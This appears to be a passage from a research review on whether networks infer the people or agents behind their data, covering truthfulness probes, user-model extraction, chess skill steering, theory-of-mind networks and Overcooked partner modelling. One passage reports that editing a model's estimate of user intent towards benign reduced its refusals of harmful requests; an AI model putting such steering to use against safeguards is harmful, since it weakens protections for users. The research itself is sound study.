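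Joshi and colleagues put the TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a language model with extra training in following instructions. They used linear probes on the model's activations, taken before it had produced any of its answer, to predict whether that answer would be truthful. The best probe reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. They say the activations probably encode the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

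Training Alpaca further on true answers raised the share of truthful answers from 39% to 74% on 164 other questions, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The facts in the training questions were unrelated to the test questions, so the experimenters infer that the model had switched to a different persona. Some of the gain could instead come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate collection of misconceptions, the share of answers that human judges rated truthful rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

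A model might also represent the truth of a statement without estimating who would write it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined a study by Marks and Tegmark in which probes learned to separate true from false comparisons of numbers and then classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy. A classifier that used only the wording of the statements scored 49% on the same transfer, about chance. So the models seem to represent truth in a way that goes beyond wording. The result is compatible with a truthful persona but doesn't require one.

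### Many cues or one estimate

A reader could accept all of these results and still doubt that a language model contains any estimate of a text's author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists "a loose collection of heuristics" among its hypotheses about what a large language model might be. Angry words might make more angry words likely, the word "flour" might make "oven" more likely, and many such links could add up to good predictions.

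Hubinger and colleagues prefer to see the model as predicting the world that produced the text, including how someone collected it, and to see the author as one hidden variable among many. They consider it implausible that a capable model simulates only the author, because what people write depends so much on their surroundings. To predict the complaint about the delay, for example, a model needs to know something about airlines as well as travellers.

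The contrast between surface cues and an estimate of the author is less sharp than it sounds. Suppose there are two types of author, $a$ and $b$, and the cues $c_1,\dots,c_m$ in a text are independent once we know the type. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid c_1,\dots,c_m)}{P(b\mid c_1,\dots,c_m)}=\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{P(c_i\mid a)}{P(c_i\mid b)}.$$

In this simple case, the best possible estimate of the author is a weighted sum of surface cues. A network that computes this sum and uses it for all its later predictions has an author variable, while a network that links every cue directly to every later word does not. With 1,000 cues and 1,000 words to predict, the first design needs about 2,000 links and the second needs a million. A bias towards simple solutions should therefore favour a single estimate, although real cues are not independent, and training may not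 find the simplest solution.

The two designs also generalise differently. With a single estimate, a cue can affect a prediction even if the two never occurred together in training. Joshi and colleagues tested something similar by training small transformers on made-up arithmetic. Each training example named an agent and gave an equation. Every operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, and each agent had its own probability of using the true meaning. The data had seven agents and four operators, but four of the agents never used the fourth operator in training.

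In one version of the data, two of the three agents who used all the operators were nearly always truthful and the third was nearly always untruthful. The network predicted true answers on the fourth operator from an agent who had been truthful on the other three, and false answers from one who had been untruthful. In the other version, each of the three agents was truthful on only two operators, with little overlap. The pattern no longer held, and the network even predicted false answers on the fourth operator from the most truthful of the four agents.

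No training equation linked those four agents to the fourth operator, so the network must have relied on what the agents had in common. When there were consistent groups, probes could decode both the true and the false answer before the network gave either one, with accuracies between 79% and 100%, compared with below 50% for unrelated answers. The network apparently computed both answers and then selected one based on the agent.

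Of the experiments here, this one most directly separates a shared variable from individual associations. But each equation began with the agent's name, so the network didn't have to work out from the text who was writing. The agents' truthfulness is also only a set of probabilities, so an agent who lies on purpose and one who is sincerely mistaken would produce the same equations.

In real conversations, a model's estimate of a person's traits is hard to separate from the wording that reveals those traits. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model, with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg trained a classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, without using a language model, and reached 92% to 98%.

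The probes' high scores therefore don't show whether the model had inferred anything about the user beyond what the words gave away. As Garg points out, language models had played the users and written their messages to reveal the attribute, so a user model and a simple word count would both do well. When he trained his classifier on conversations by one language model and tested it on those by another, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so part of what it had learned was specific to how the first model played the role.

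### Estimates of intention

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) had users introduce themselves, with or without stating their demographic group. Their probes identified the group with 100% accuracy from the models' middle layers onwards. Such a probe may detect little besides the introduction. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on messages to which they had added explicit statements about the user. In Llama 3.1, these probes scored 0.99 on new messages of the same kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where the target was the model's own view of the user.

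Holmov and colleagues therefore started from natural conversations. They defined 13 attributes, including gender, income, emotional state and whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about each. They compressed the model's activations at the end of the conversation, before any question, into 128 numbers. A second copy of the model received these numbers and the question, but not the conversation. They trained only the compression and the method of inserting the numbers, until the second copy's answers resembled the first copy's.

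If the second copy answers correctly, the 128 numbers must contain the first copy's estimate of the user. The experimenters could then change that estimate by editing the numbers. In Llama 3.1, moving the numbers towards a different value of an attribute flipped 78% of the model's answers about that attribute. The same edit to the uncompressed activations flipped 21%, and a random change flipped 13%. In examples of free writing, such edits changed a story's protagonist or a film recommendation. Moving the estimate of the user's intent towards benign made the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

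This is much stronger evidence than the older probes provide, because the estimate comes from ordinary conversation and affects what the model does. It is less clear that the estimate is of *intention*. Changing one attribute flipped 37% of the answers about the other twelve, and the direction from adversarial to benign intent was nearly the same as the directions from hostile to conversational style, from distrust of AI to trust, and from low to high tolerance of errors. The models may have one broad impression of a difficult or agreeable user that barely separates purpose from tone. All three models had also been trained further as assistants, so we can't attribute the result to predicting text alone.

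Simple probes detected the attributes at least as well in the uncompressed activations, yet changing those activations had much less effect (21% versus 78%). Conversely, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a direction in a Gemma model that was almost useless for telling true statements from false ones, with a score of 0.596 where guessing gives 0.5. Pushing the activations along it still changed the model's behaviour. So even if a probe along some direction can't detect the author's purpose, that direction may still affect the model's predictions.

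To tell intention from style, an experimenter has to vary the wording while keeping the intention the same. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) does this for two intentions, roughly wanting recognition and wanting an evaluation. A linear probe identified the sender's intention with 100% accuracy, even when the sender didn't state it. A classifier that only counted words scored 48% on phrasings it hadn't seen, no better than guessing.

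This result is hard to explain by vocabulary alone. But it covers only one pair of intentions, and a classifier that used word order might have done better than the one that counted words. The converse experiment would also be useful, in which the opening words are identical and only an earlier fact about the situation reveals whether the traveller wants a refund or wants to warn others.

The same paper reports that models represent what a sender wants more reliably than they act on it, and that some still gave replies that missed the sender's intent. In such cases, Andreas's first claim holds, but his second may not.

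## Chess moves by many players and by one engine

Chess allows a closer comparison than text and puzzles do, because the rules and the object of the game stay the same whether thousands of amateurs choose the moves or one program does. It also has a hidden variable that researchers can check. Each player has an Elo rating, a number calculated from past results, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score:

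$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

Here $E_A$ is player $A$'s expected points per game against player $B$, counting a draw as half a point. A player rated 2050 should score about 95% against one rated 1550.

### Inferring the strength of the players

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers with 25 and 50 million parameters on 16 million games from the chess website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learned only to predict the next character. Nobody gave them the rules, the position on the board or the players' ratings. The larger network still made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

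A network that can judge the players' strength should predict their moves better, since a beginner often overlooks a threat that an expert would meet. Karvonen first used a linear probe to estimate White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. It was off by 150 points on average, but a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215, because most of the players had similar ratings. He then had the probe separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% on an untrained network of the same size. Even random weights preserve some features of the text in the activations, and those features evidently differ between strong and weak players' games, so only the difference of 21 percentage points reflects what the network learned.

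The probe doesn't show that the network uses this information. To test that, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the difference to the activations $x$ while the network was playing:

$$x' = x+\alpha\,(\bar{x}_{\text{strong}}-\bar{x}_{\text{weak}}).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and a negative $\alpha$ should make the network play worse. The network played against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, roughly 1300 Elo. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves.

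| Score of the larger network over 5,000 games | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The most informative result is the rise from 16.7% to 43.2%. Many kinds of damage would make a network play worse, so the drops alone are weak evidence, but an arbitrary change to the activations is unlikely to more than double its score. The network must already have been able to find better moves in these positions. It probably predicted more weak moves because a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between weak players. The probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. If the positions had merely been too unfamiliar for the network, raising its estimate of the players' skill should not have helped.

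The improvement was small in games that began from the normal starting position. Karvonen suggests that the average rating in the training data, 1690, was already above what the network could manage, which left little room to improve.

He also tried a direction taken from the probe's own weights. It raised the score after random moves to 42.2%, almost as much as the difference of averages did. So the information the probe found seems close to what the network uses to predict moves.

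The figures come from the best of several layers and sizes of change that Karvonen tried, so they may slightly overstate the effect. "Skill" may also be too specific a name for what the vector represents. Karvonen added the same vector at every character, whichever side was to move, and opponents on chess websites usually have similar ratings, so the network could have a single estimate of how good the play in a game is rather than a separate estimate for each player.

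### One engine as the judge

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, also started from 10 million Lichess games, but trained their networks to predict Stockfish 16's estimates rather than the human moves. Stockfish took 50 milliseconds per move to estimate the chance of winning for every legal move in about 530 million positions from those games, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. Given a position and a move, a transformer learned to predict which of 128 equal intervals Stockfish's estimate would fall into.

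The largest network (270 million parameters) rates all legal moves and picks the best, without searching ahead. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per move, reached 2713 against programs. Ruoss and colleagues think the network's ratings may differ because the two pools of opponents are hard to compare, humans resign lost games, and the network's occasional tactical mistakes hurt it more against programs.

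The human players vary, but they affect only which positions appear in the data. Stockfish supplies every value the network has to predict, so the network has no differences between evaluators to infer.

If a second engine had supplied a random half of the values, the network still couldn't have inferred which engine had judged a given position. Ruoss and colleagues shuffled the positions, and each sample contains only one value, like the puzzle sheets with a single puzzle each.

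A choice by the network's human designers also affects its play. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves instead of a score, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such cases as a 100% chance of winning. The network therefore isn't trained to prefer a mate in three moves to a mate in five. In overwhelmingly won positions it sometimes switches between plans and can end up drawing. The experimenters had to add a rule that consults Stockfish when the five best moves all score above 99%. This looks like an absorbed designer, because a convention chosen by people affects every game and the network needs no information about those people to follow it. However, Ruoss and colleagues tested how well the network predicts and plays, not whether it represents the judge internally.

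### Controlling the comparison

Comparing these two networks doesn't establish that many players lead a network to represent the move-maker and a single engine does not, because the networks differ in more than the number of move-makers. Karvonen's network receives every move so far, whereas Ruoss and colleagues' network receives a single position with almost no history. The second network couldn't assess a player from earlier moves even if its training rewarded doing so. The networks also differ in size and in what they predict, and Ruoss and colleagues warn that comparisons between chess systems with different inputs and training come with many caveats.

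In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) trained two transformers with the same inputs and architecture on the board game Othello. The first was trained on 5 million games generated by a program, which drew one of four player types for each game. Each type favoured a different corner of the board. On 80% of turns, the program played the legal move that the type preferred most, and otherwise it moved at random. The second transformer was trained on games in which all moves were random.

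A linear probe identified the player type with 99% accuracy in the first network and 93% in the second. Player types were never useful to the second network, so most of the probe's success comes from the board, where discs accumulate in the favoured corner. The gap suggests that the first network may represent the type as well, but Baldwin's interventions only partly confirmed this. Pushing the activations from "top left" to "top right" changed the network's top-ranked move, but the old one still ranked above the other legal moves. Baldwin couldn't switch the ranking to favour the opposite corner at all, and the interventions also disrupted the network's representation of the board.

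The comparison would be cleaner if the second network had learned from a player with a preference, such as the top-left type alone. If the network had absorbed that player into its prior, it should expect top-left moves from the first turn and keep expecting them when someone else is playing.

Karvonen has already trained a chess network that could be used for a similar test. An earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024), describes a 16-layer network trained on 5 million games between copies of Stockfish. White always played at a strength of 3200, while Black's strength ranged from 1300 to 3200. A probe recovered the contents of the squares with 99.2% accuracy, but the post lists "N/A" for skill, and the later paper covers only networks trained on human games. So he has published no skill probe for this network.

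This data pairs a player of constant strength with opponents of varying strength. An experimenter could train three networks of equal size on equal numbers of full transcripts of Stockfish games. In the first set, both sides would always play at a rating of 3200. In the second, only Black's strength would vary, as in Karvonen's data, and in the third, both sides' strength would vary. The experimenter would then test all three networks on the same games, including some in which White plays badly. If a network absorbs a constant player into its prior, the first network should keep predicting strong moves for a side that has blundered. The second should predict weaker moves for Black after its blunders but not for White, and the third should do so for both. Probes for each side's strength, with the first network as the baseline, would show whether the networks differ internally, and interventions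 would show whether the difference affects their predictions.

Blunders change the position as well as the evidence about the player. The experimenter could therefore use pairs of games that reach the same position, one through sound moves and the other through blunders that cancel out. The best move is then the same in both games, so if a network predicts a weaker move in one of them, it is probably using the history to judge the player.

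### Networks that receive the ratings

Experimenters give some chess networks the players' strength as an input. Maia-2, which Tang and colleagues built in 2024, predicts the move a human would make in a given position. Its input includes a rating category for each player, one of 11 ranging from below 1100 to 2000 and above. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines how the network uses these categories. Each category has a learned vector that alters the network's attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of its input, so the predicted move for the same position can change with the players' ratings.

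The experimenters collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for the weakest players and the best move for stronger ones. To test whether the network stops encoding threats to pieces when set to a low rating, they trained linear probes for 172 facts about a position, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

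They then retrained only the output layer, separately for each type of fact. For players rated below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the new layer only on activations from the highest rating and applied it to the lowest, the share was still 80.0%. So Maia-2 has most of the information it needs to find the best move even when it predicts that a weak player will miss it.

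A network that learns from many players therefore doesn't need separate chess knowledge for each skill level. It can share the knowledge and let an estimate of the player determine how that knowledge affects the move. Karvonen's network may do something similar. Skill was easiest to decode at its last layer, and he suspects that the network computes the position and possible moves in parallel with the players' skill, and that the skill estimate then influences the predicted move. Jiao and colleagues caution that retraining the output layer doesn't reveal where Maia-2 itself makes the adjustment, since the ratings enter the network earlier. These experiments also can't show whether Maia-2 would have inferred the ratings if it hadn't been given them.

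In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Maia-3, a successor to Maia-2 that also receives the ratings. It predicts the exact human move 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. Unlike Maia-2, it also receives the seven previous positions, which substantially improved its predictions. Extending the history to 31 positions brought no significant further gain. Since the network already had the ratings, the previous positions must contain other useful information. Monroe and colleagues point out that players form plans and reveal weaknesses. If the network infers plans from recent moves, that would be closer to inferring intentions than anything in the skill experiments. However, a simple habit, such as replying near the opponent's last move, could also produce some of the gain.

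Monroe and colleagues also trained this architecture on games that one engine, Leela Chess Zero, played against itself. Different inputs confound the comparison between Karvonen's network and Ruoss and colleagues' network. Comparing how much the previous positions help this architecture predict human moves and Leela's moves would avoid that problem. If the previous positions help because the network infers something about the player from them, they should help less with Leela's moves.

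### Individual players

Recognising an individual player is harder than estimating a rating. Monroe and colleagues mention that McIlroy-Young and colleagues reliably identified players from a few of their games. But Karvonen's network receives only one game at a time, which may be too little to recognise anyone, and most players' habits will also be rare in the data.

Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, argue that networks trained on many players' games tend to blur individual styles into an average. They made ten copies of Karvonen's larger network and trained each further on one grandmaster's games, counting only errors in predicting that player's moves. Each copy has only one player to imitate, so it can absorb that player's habits into its weights. Frisoni and colleagues combined the five strongest copies into a larger network with a component that chooses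 among them at every move. That component can learn which copy suits a position without working out who is playing.

Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, likewise trained 14 separate networks to imitate individual top players. Maia4All (Tang et al., 2025) instead uses one shared network and represents each player by a vector. It can model a new player from as few as 20 games because it starts from the vectors of similar players. In both designs, the experimenter specifies whose moves to predict. How the experimenter divides the games therefore determines whether a grandmaster is a constant built into the network's weights or a variable that the network takes as input.

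### Skill is not a goal

Skill is a trait of an agent, like the ages and home towns that language models infer from people's writing. It affects how well players pursue their goal. Almost everyone in the Lichess data has the same goal, winning, so the network doesn't have to infer it. Karvonen's intervention could work equally well in a network that represents players as trying to win and in one that has only learned which moves are common at each skill level.

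A test of whether a chess network infers goals would need players with different goals. For example, a teacher might lose on purpose to encourage a pupil, and make the same early blunders as a beginner. If the opponent then allows checkmate in one move, a beginner will probably play it, but the teacher won't. A network that had inferred only low skill would predict checkmate from both.

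## Predicting or partnering one agent and a population of agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) created populations of artificial agents with different goals and trained a network to predict the agents' behaviour. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.

Their network, the ToMnet, predicts the behaviour of agents in small mazes and has three parts. The *character net* summarises recordings of an agent's past episodes in a short list of numbers, the character embedding $e_{\text{char}}$. The *mental-state net* summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode as $e_{\text{mental}}$. The *prediction net* takes both summaries and the current state of the maze, and predicts the agent's next move. In most experiments it also predicts which object the agent will take and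 which squares the agent will visit. The three parts are trained together, and the network never receives the agents' rewards or identities.

Rabinowitz and colleagues distinguish a *general theory of mind* from an *agent-specific theory of mind*, and describe them as a prior and a posterior. The general theory is stored in the network's weights and covers what all the training agents have in common. The network forms the agent-specific theory by observing one agent. The general theory could contain either habits or a fixed purpose that all the agents share.

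### What the observer stores and what it infers

The simplest agents choose among five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put) with fixed probabilities, whatever the maze looks like. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each agent's probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities. Its parameter $\alpha$ determines how varied an agent's actions are. With $\alpha=0.01$, a typical agent takes the same action almost every time, while with $\alpha=3$ it mixes all five. They call the agents with a given $\alpha$ a species. For each species, they sampled 1,000 agents and trained a separate ToMnet on them.

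Each ToMnet saw between 0 and 10 past actions of an agent and had to predict another one. If the agent took action $a$ in $n_a$ of $N$ observations, the best possible prediction is

$$P(a)=\frac{n_a+\alpha}{N+5\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is the add-one rule from the topic model. After a single step to the left, an observer should expect another with probability 96% if $\alpha=0.01$, but only 25% if $\alpha=3$. The trained networks came close to the ideal predictions. Because $\alpha$ was the same for the whole species, each network could store it in its weights and only had to infer the individual agent's habits. When the experimenters mixed the two species, $\alpha$ varied as well, and the network learned to infer an agent's species from its actions.

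As $\alpha$ grows, the agents become as similar as the five editors with the same house rules, and the formula approaches 20% for every action, whatever the observations are.

The agents in the next experiment pursued goals in 11×11 mazes, each with up to four walls and four objects in random places. Each agent had its own fixed rewards for the objects, usually with one clear favourite. It lost a small amount of reward for every step and always planned the best route. The ToMnet was given single moves from up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved with the number of moves. Even with no past moves, its predictions were better than chance. It predicted, for instance, that an agent would move out of a corner or take the only object within reach, as any agent in this population would.

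The ToMnet could also combine an inferred preference with what it had learned about all agents. After observing an agent that preferred the pink object, it still predicted that the agent would take the blue one if walled in with it, because taking any object ends the episode and avoids the penalty for further steps.

In a variant, each step carried a large penalty for 20% of the agents, so these agents usually went to the nearest object. If an agent had made a long detour to the orange object, the ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange from anywhere in a new maze. If an agent had taken a nearby green object, the ToMnet predicted with less confidence that it would choose green again. The ToMnet thus treated a choice as stronger evidence of a preference when the agent had travelled farther to make it.

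The last population consisted of neural networks that had learned from rewards to reach a subgoal and then take a preferred object. There were three species: blind agents, agents that saw the surrounding 5×5 squares but had no memory, and agents with both sight and memory. For each species, the experimenters trained ten networks with different random seeds. They made four versions of each network by relabelling the objects in its input, so that, for example, one that used to seek blue would now seek pink. This gave them 120 agents for training, and they made another 120 for testing.

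On the test agents, the full ToMnet's average loss for the next action was 0.73. A version without the character and mental-state nets, which received only the current state of the maze, had a loss of 1.12. If the losses are in nats, as is usual, guessing uniformly among five actions would give a loss of 1.61. General knowledge about the agents therefore reduced the loss by roughly 0.49 nats per action, and inference about the particular agent and episode reduced it by another 0.39. When the experimenters swapped character embeddings between agents, the loss rose to 1.69, worse than guessing, so the prediction net does use the embedding.

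At first, Rabinowitz and colleagues could find little structure in the eight numbers of the embedding. They then made the character net produce a probability distribution $q$ over embeddings, based on the agent's past episodes $\tau$, and added a penalty to the loss:

$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(e_{\text{char}}\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(e_{\text{char}})\big).$$

Here $p$ is a fixed normal distribution that is the same for every agent, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $q$ departs from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Encoding any information about an individual agent now increased the network's loss. Two of the eight dimensions encoded the agent's species and two its preferred object, while the other four collapsed to the prior $p$. The embedding also divided the agents without memory into two groups that followed walls in opposite directions, a difference the experimenters hadn't known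 about.

A network can learn an embedding for each source even if the sources don't have minds. Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018), in *Theory of Machine Networks*, applied a similar design to 54 simulated cars. Their network formed an embedding of each car from 100 pairs of control inputs and resulting movements, which helped it predict how the car would move next. The embeddings of SUVs lay close together, probably because SUVs are heavy.

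### If every agent wanted the same object

Suppose all the goal-seeking agents wanted the blue object and had the same costs. An agent's past episodes would then provide no information about its future behaviour that didn't also apply to every other agent. With the penalty in place, any departure of $q$ from $p$ would raise the loss without improving a prediction, so all eight dimensions should collapse to the prior. In the experiment, something similar happened with the blind agents. Their preferred object can't be inferred from their movements, and the dimensions for preference stayed at the prior.

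The prediction net would still have to work out how an agent gets to the blue object in a maze it has never seen. There are about 24 billion ways to place one agent and four objects on 121 squares, even before adding walls. The ToMnet trained on 2 million batches of 16 examples, so it saw at most 32 million situations. It couldn't have memorised a move for each arrangement and would need a more general method. It could represent blue as the goal and find an efficient route to it, which would be a fixed-purpose model, or it could use rules such as "move towards blue, and follow any wall in the way". The rules would do well in most mazes with few walls, but might fail where the best route starts by leading away from the object. An empty character embedding would be compatible with either method.

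A further experiment suggests that the general theory of mind can capture more than habits. When an agent reached its subgoal, the other objects swapped places with a probability of 10%. An agent that couldn't see the swap would often head for the place where its favourite object used to be. The ToMnet saw the whole maze, including the swap, yet correctly predicted that the agent would act on outdated information. Its predictions were qualitatively the same when its training data contained no swaps.

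So the weights encoded some knowledge about these agents that also applied to an unfamiliar event. That knowledge may have been quite simple, for example that objects far from an agent have little effect on its next move. The ToMnet did not learn a sharp limit to how far the agents could see, and it overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the ToMnet on more than one agent in every experiment in the paper and its appendix. The smallest population they describe is the 40 agents with sight and memory in the swap experiment, which had four different favourite objects among them. The case in which every agent wants the same thing is therefore still a thought experiment.

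### A partner as part of the environment

The ToMnet only watches. A learner that has to act together with someone else faces a slightly different problem, because it needs to choose good actions and doesn't have to predict its partner as such. Suppose that in state $s$ the learner takes action $a$ and its partner takes action $b$ with probability $\pi(b\mid s)$. If $T(s'\mid s,a,b)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, the learner can average over the partner's actions:

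$$T'(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The same averaging works for rewards, and the result is an ordinary single-agent environment. For the learner, a partner who puts an onion in the pot whenever there is room is much like a conveyor belt that delivers onions.

This only works if $\pi$ is stationary, meaning that the partner always responds to a given state with the same probabilities. If the partner learns during the game, $T'$ changes over time. If the learner meets different partners, each one produces a different $T'$, and earlier events in the episode are evidence about which one applies. With one stationary partner, the learner can store everything it needs in its weights, as a policy that works well in that environment.

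Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used this method in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. Both get 20 points for each soup. The researchers trained some agents by self-play, with copies of themselves as partners. They trained others with a network that had already learned to imitate recorded human players, and treated this partner's actions as part of the environment's dynamics. They tested both kinds of agent with a different imitation of human players and with real people.

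The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the imitation human. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while the human was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would walk in one particular direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. This is the behaviour to expect from a learner that has absorbed its partner into its prior and then meets someone else.

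In a study with 60 people, agents trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same in the other two. Across all five kitchens, the difference was statistically significant ($p=0.01$) only after Carroll and colleagues excluded broken games and games in which people didn't try to cooperate. With those games included, it just missed significance ($p=0.06$).

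The better agents had also ended their training with a single partner, the human model for their kitchen. They had absorbed this partner, which was more like the people in the test. They had no memory, so they could use a partner's earlier behaviour only where it had affected the current state of the kitchen. Their advantage therefore doesn't show that they inferred anything about the individual they were playing with.

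A stored model of one partner can also fail with a new partner that is quite similar. Carroll and colleagues paired a planning program with an imitation of human players. The program did well when it had an exact model of that partner. When its model was a different imitation of human players, the pair often got stuck in loops and scored little.

### Training with a population of partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained agents with many partners and no human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, starts with 32 agents that learn separately by self-play and develop different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers saved a copy of each agent before training, halfway to its final score and at the end, giving them partners at three levels of skill. They then froze all these partners and trained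 a new agent with a randomly chosen one in each episode.

They also trained agents with less varied populations. The table gives the average number of soups that an agent and a partner it hadn't met in training delivered per episode.

| Partners in training | With a model of human players | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 agents at three levels of skill | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
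| 32 fully trained agents | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 32 fully trained agents with four architectures | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Variety in the partners' skill mattered more than the number of partners. When trained with four self-play agents at three skill levels each, the new agent delivered 8.4 soups with the human model, compared with 4.7 when trained with 32 experts. Keeping the three skill levels but increasing the number of self-play agents from 32 to 128 raised the score only from 10.6 to 10.8.

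In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play agents delivered significantly more soups than agents trained by self-play or with a human model, and people preferred them as partners.

We can't tell from these scores whether the agents inferred who their partner was. They had memory, so they could have. But training with many partners may also lead to a single way of playing that works tolerably with everyone. In kitchens with two pots, for instance, the Fictitious Co-Play agents used both about equally often, much as people do. They may have adapted to each partner's choice of pot, or they may have learned that it is generally safer not to favor one.

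### When agents infer their partner

A predictor gains from identifying its source whenever the sources behave differently and the samples are long enough. An actor gains only if the differences affect what it should do. Let $Q_z(a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ with a partner of type $z$. For a single decision, the gain from knowing the type is

$$G=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\max_a Q_z(a)\big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}_z\big[Q_z(a)\big].$$

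Suppose half the partners are good at cooking and half at serving, and a pair makes 10 soups if the partner does what they are good at and 4 otherwise. If the learner assigns the tasks, it can expect 10 soups when it knows the partner's type and 7 when it doesn't, so $G=3$. If someone else assigns the tasks and the learner's best action is the same for both types, $G=0$, although knowing the type would still help predict the partner's movements. If there is only one type of partner, $G$ is always zero.

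Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested a very similar situation in Overcooked. The learner was a network with memory, trained only on the reward for soups. Its partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served soup, and it could tell its partner at any time which of the two tasks to do. For comparison, the researchers trained one network with one constant partner, and another with the full range of partners but no control over their tasks.

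They then paired all three networks with 46 partners and trained linear probes to read the partners' speeds from the networks' memory. The probes did no better than chance at the start of an episode, but their accuracy rose as the episode went on. Accuracy was highest for the network that had trained with varied partners and controlled their tasks, followed by the network that had trained with only one partner, and lowest for the network that had trained with varied partners but couldn't control their tasks.

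This experiment is relevant even though a partner, unlike a task designer, doesn't choose the tasks or the scoring. It varies the number of agents behind the training data and then looks for a representation of them. Variety made a difference in the expected direction, though it wasn't enough on its own. The network without control was trained with just as many partners, but an estimate of their speeds was of little use to it.

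The single-partner network never needed to distinguish partners, yet the probes could partly recover their speeds. The probes probably inferred the speeds from the network's memory of recent events, much as the player type could be inferred from the Othello board. The informative result is therefore the difference between the networks. That difference could have another cause, because the network without control may have seen its partners do different things during the test.

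Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained a network with partners that sometimes changed during an episode. In the test, they replaced a partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production fell, then recovered as the network reassigned the tasks. Its memory came to resemble that of a network that had worked with the new partner throughout. They didn't test whether altering the memory directly would change the assignments, but they suggest transplanting it between episodes as a future experiment.

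In another test, the learner couldn't see its partner. A network trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that partner models emerge even in blind agents, but a more robust way of playing could also explain the scores.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained their agent with a population of self-play agents saved early, midway and late in training. They also trained it to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on the partner's actions. This gives the agent a reason to represent differences between partners even when those differences don't affect its best action.

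A linear classifier could predict from this agent's internal state whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy improved as the episode went on. The agent also acted differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest available pot if the partner was well trained, but walked to the other pot to complete a soup there if the partner was a beginner. When 73 people played with the agents, the classifier's estimate of their skill loosely matched the experience they reported.

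The classifier found no such information in an agent trained by self-play in equally varied kitchens, so varied surroundings didn't lead that agent to represent its partner's skill. But the agent also wasn't trained to predict the next state, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that objective from the effect of varied partners. Separating them would require giving the self-play agent the same objective.

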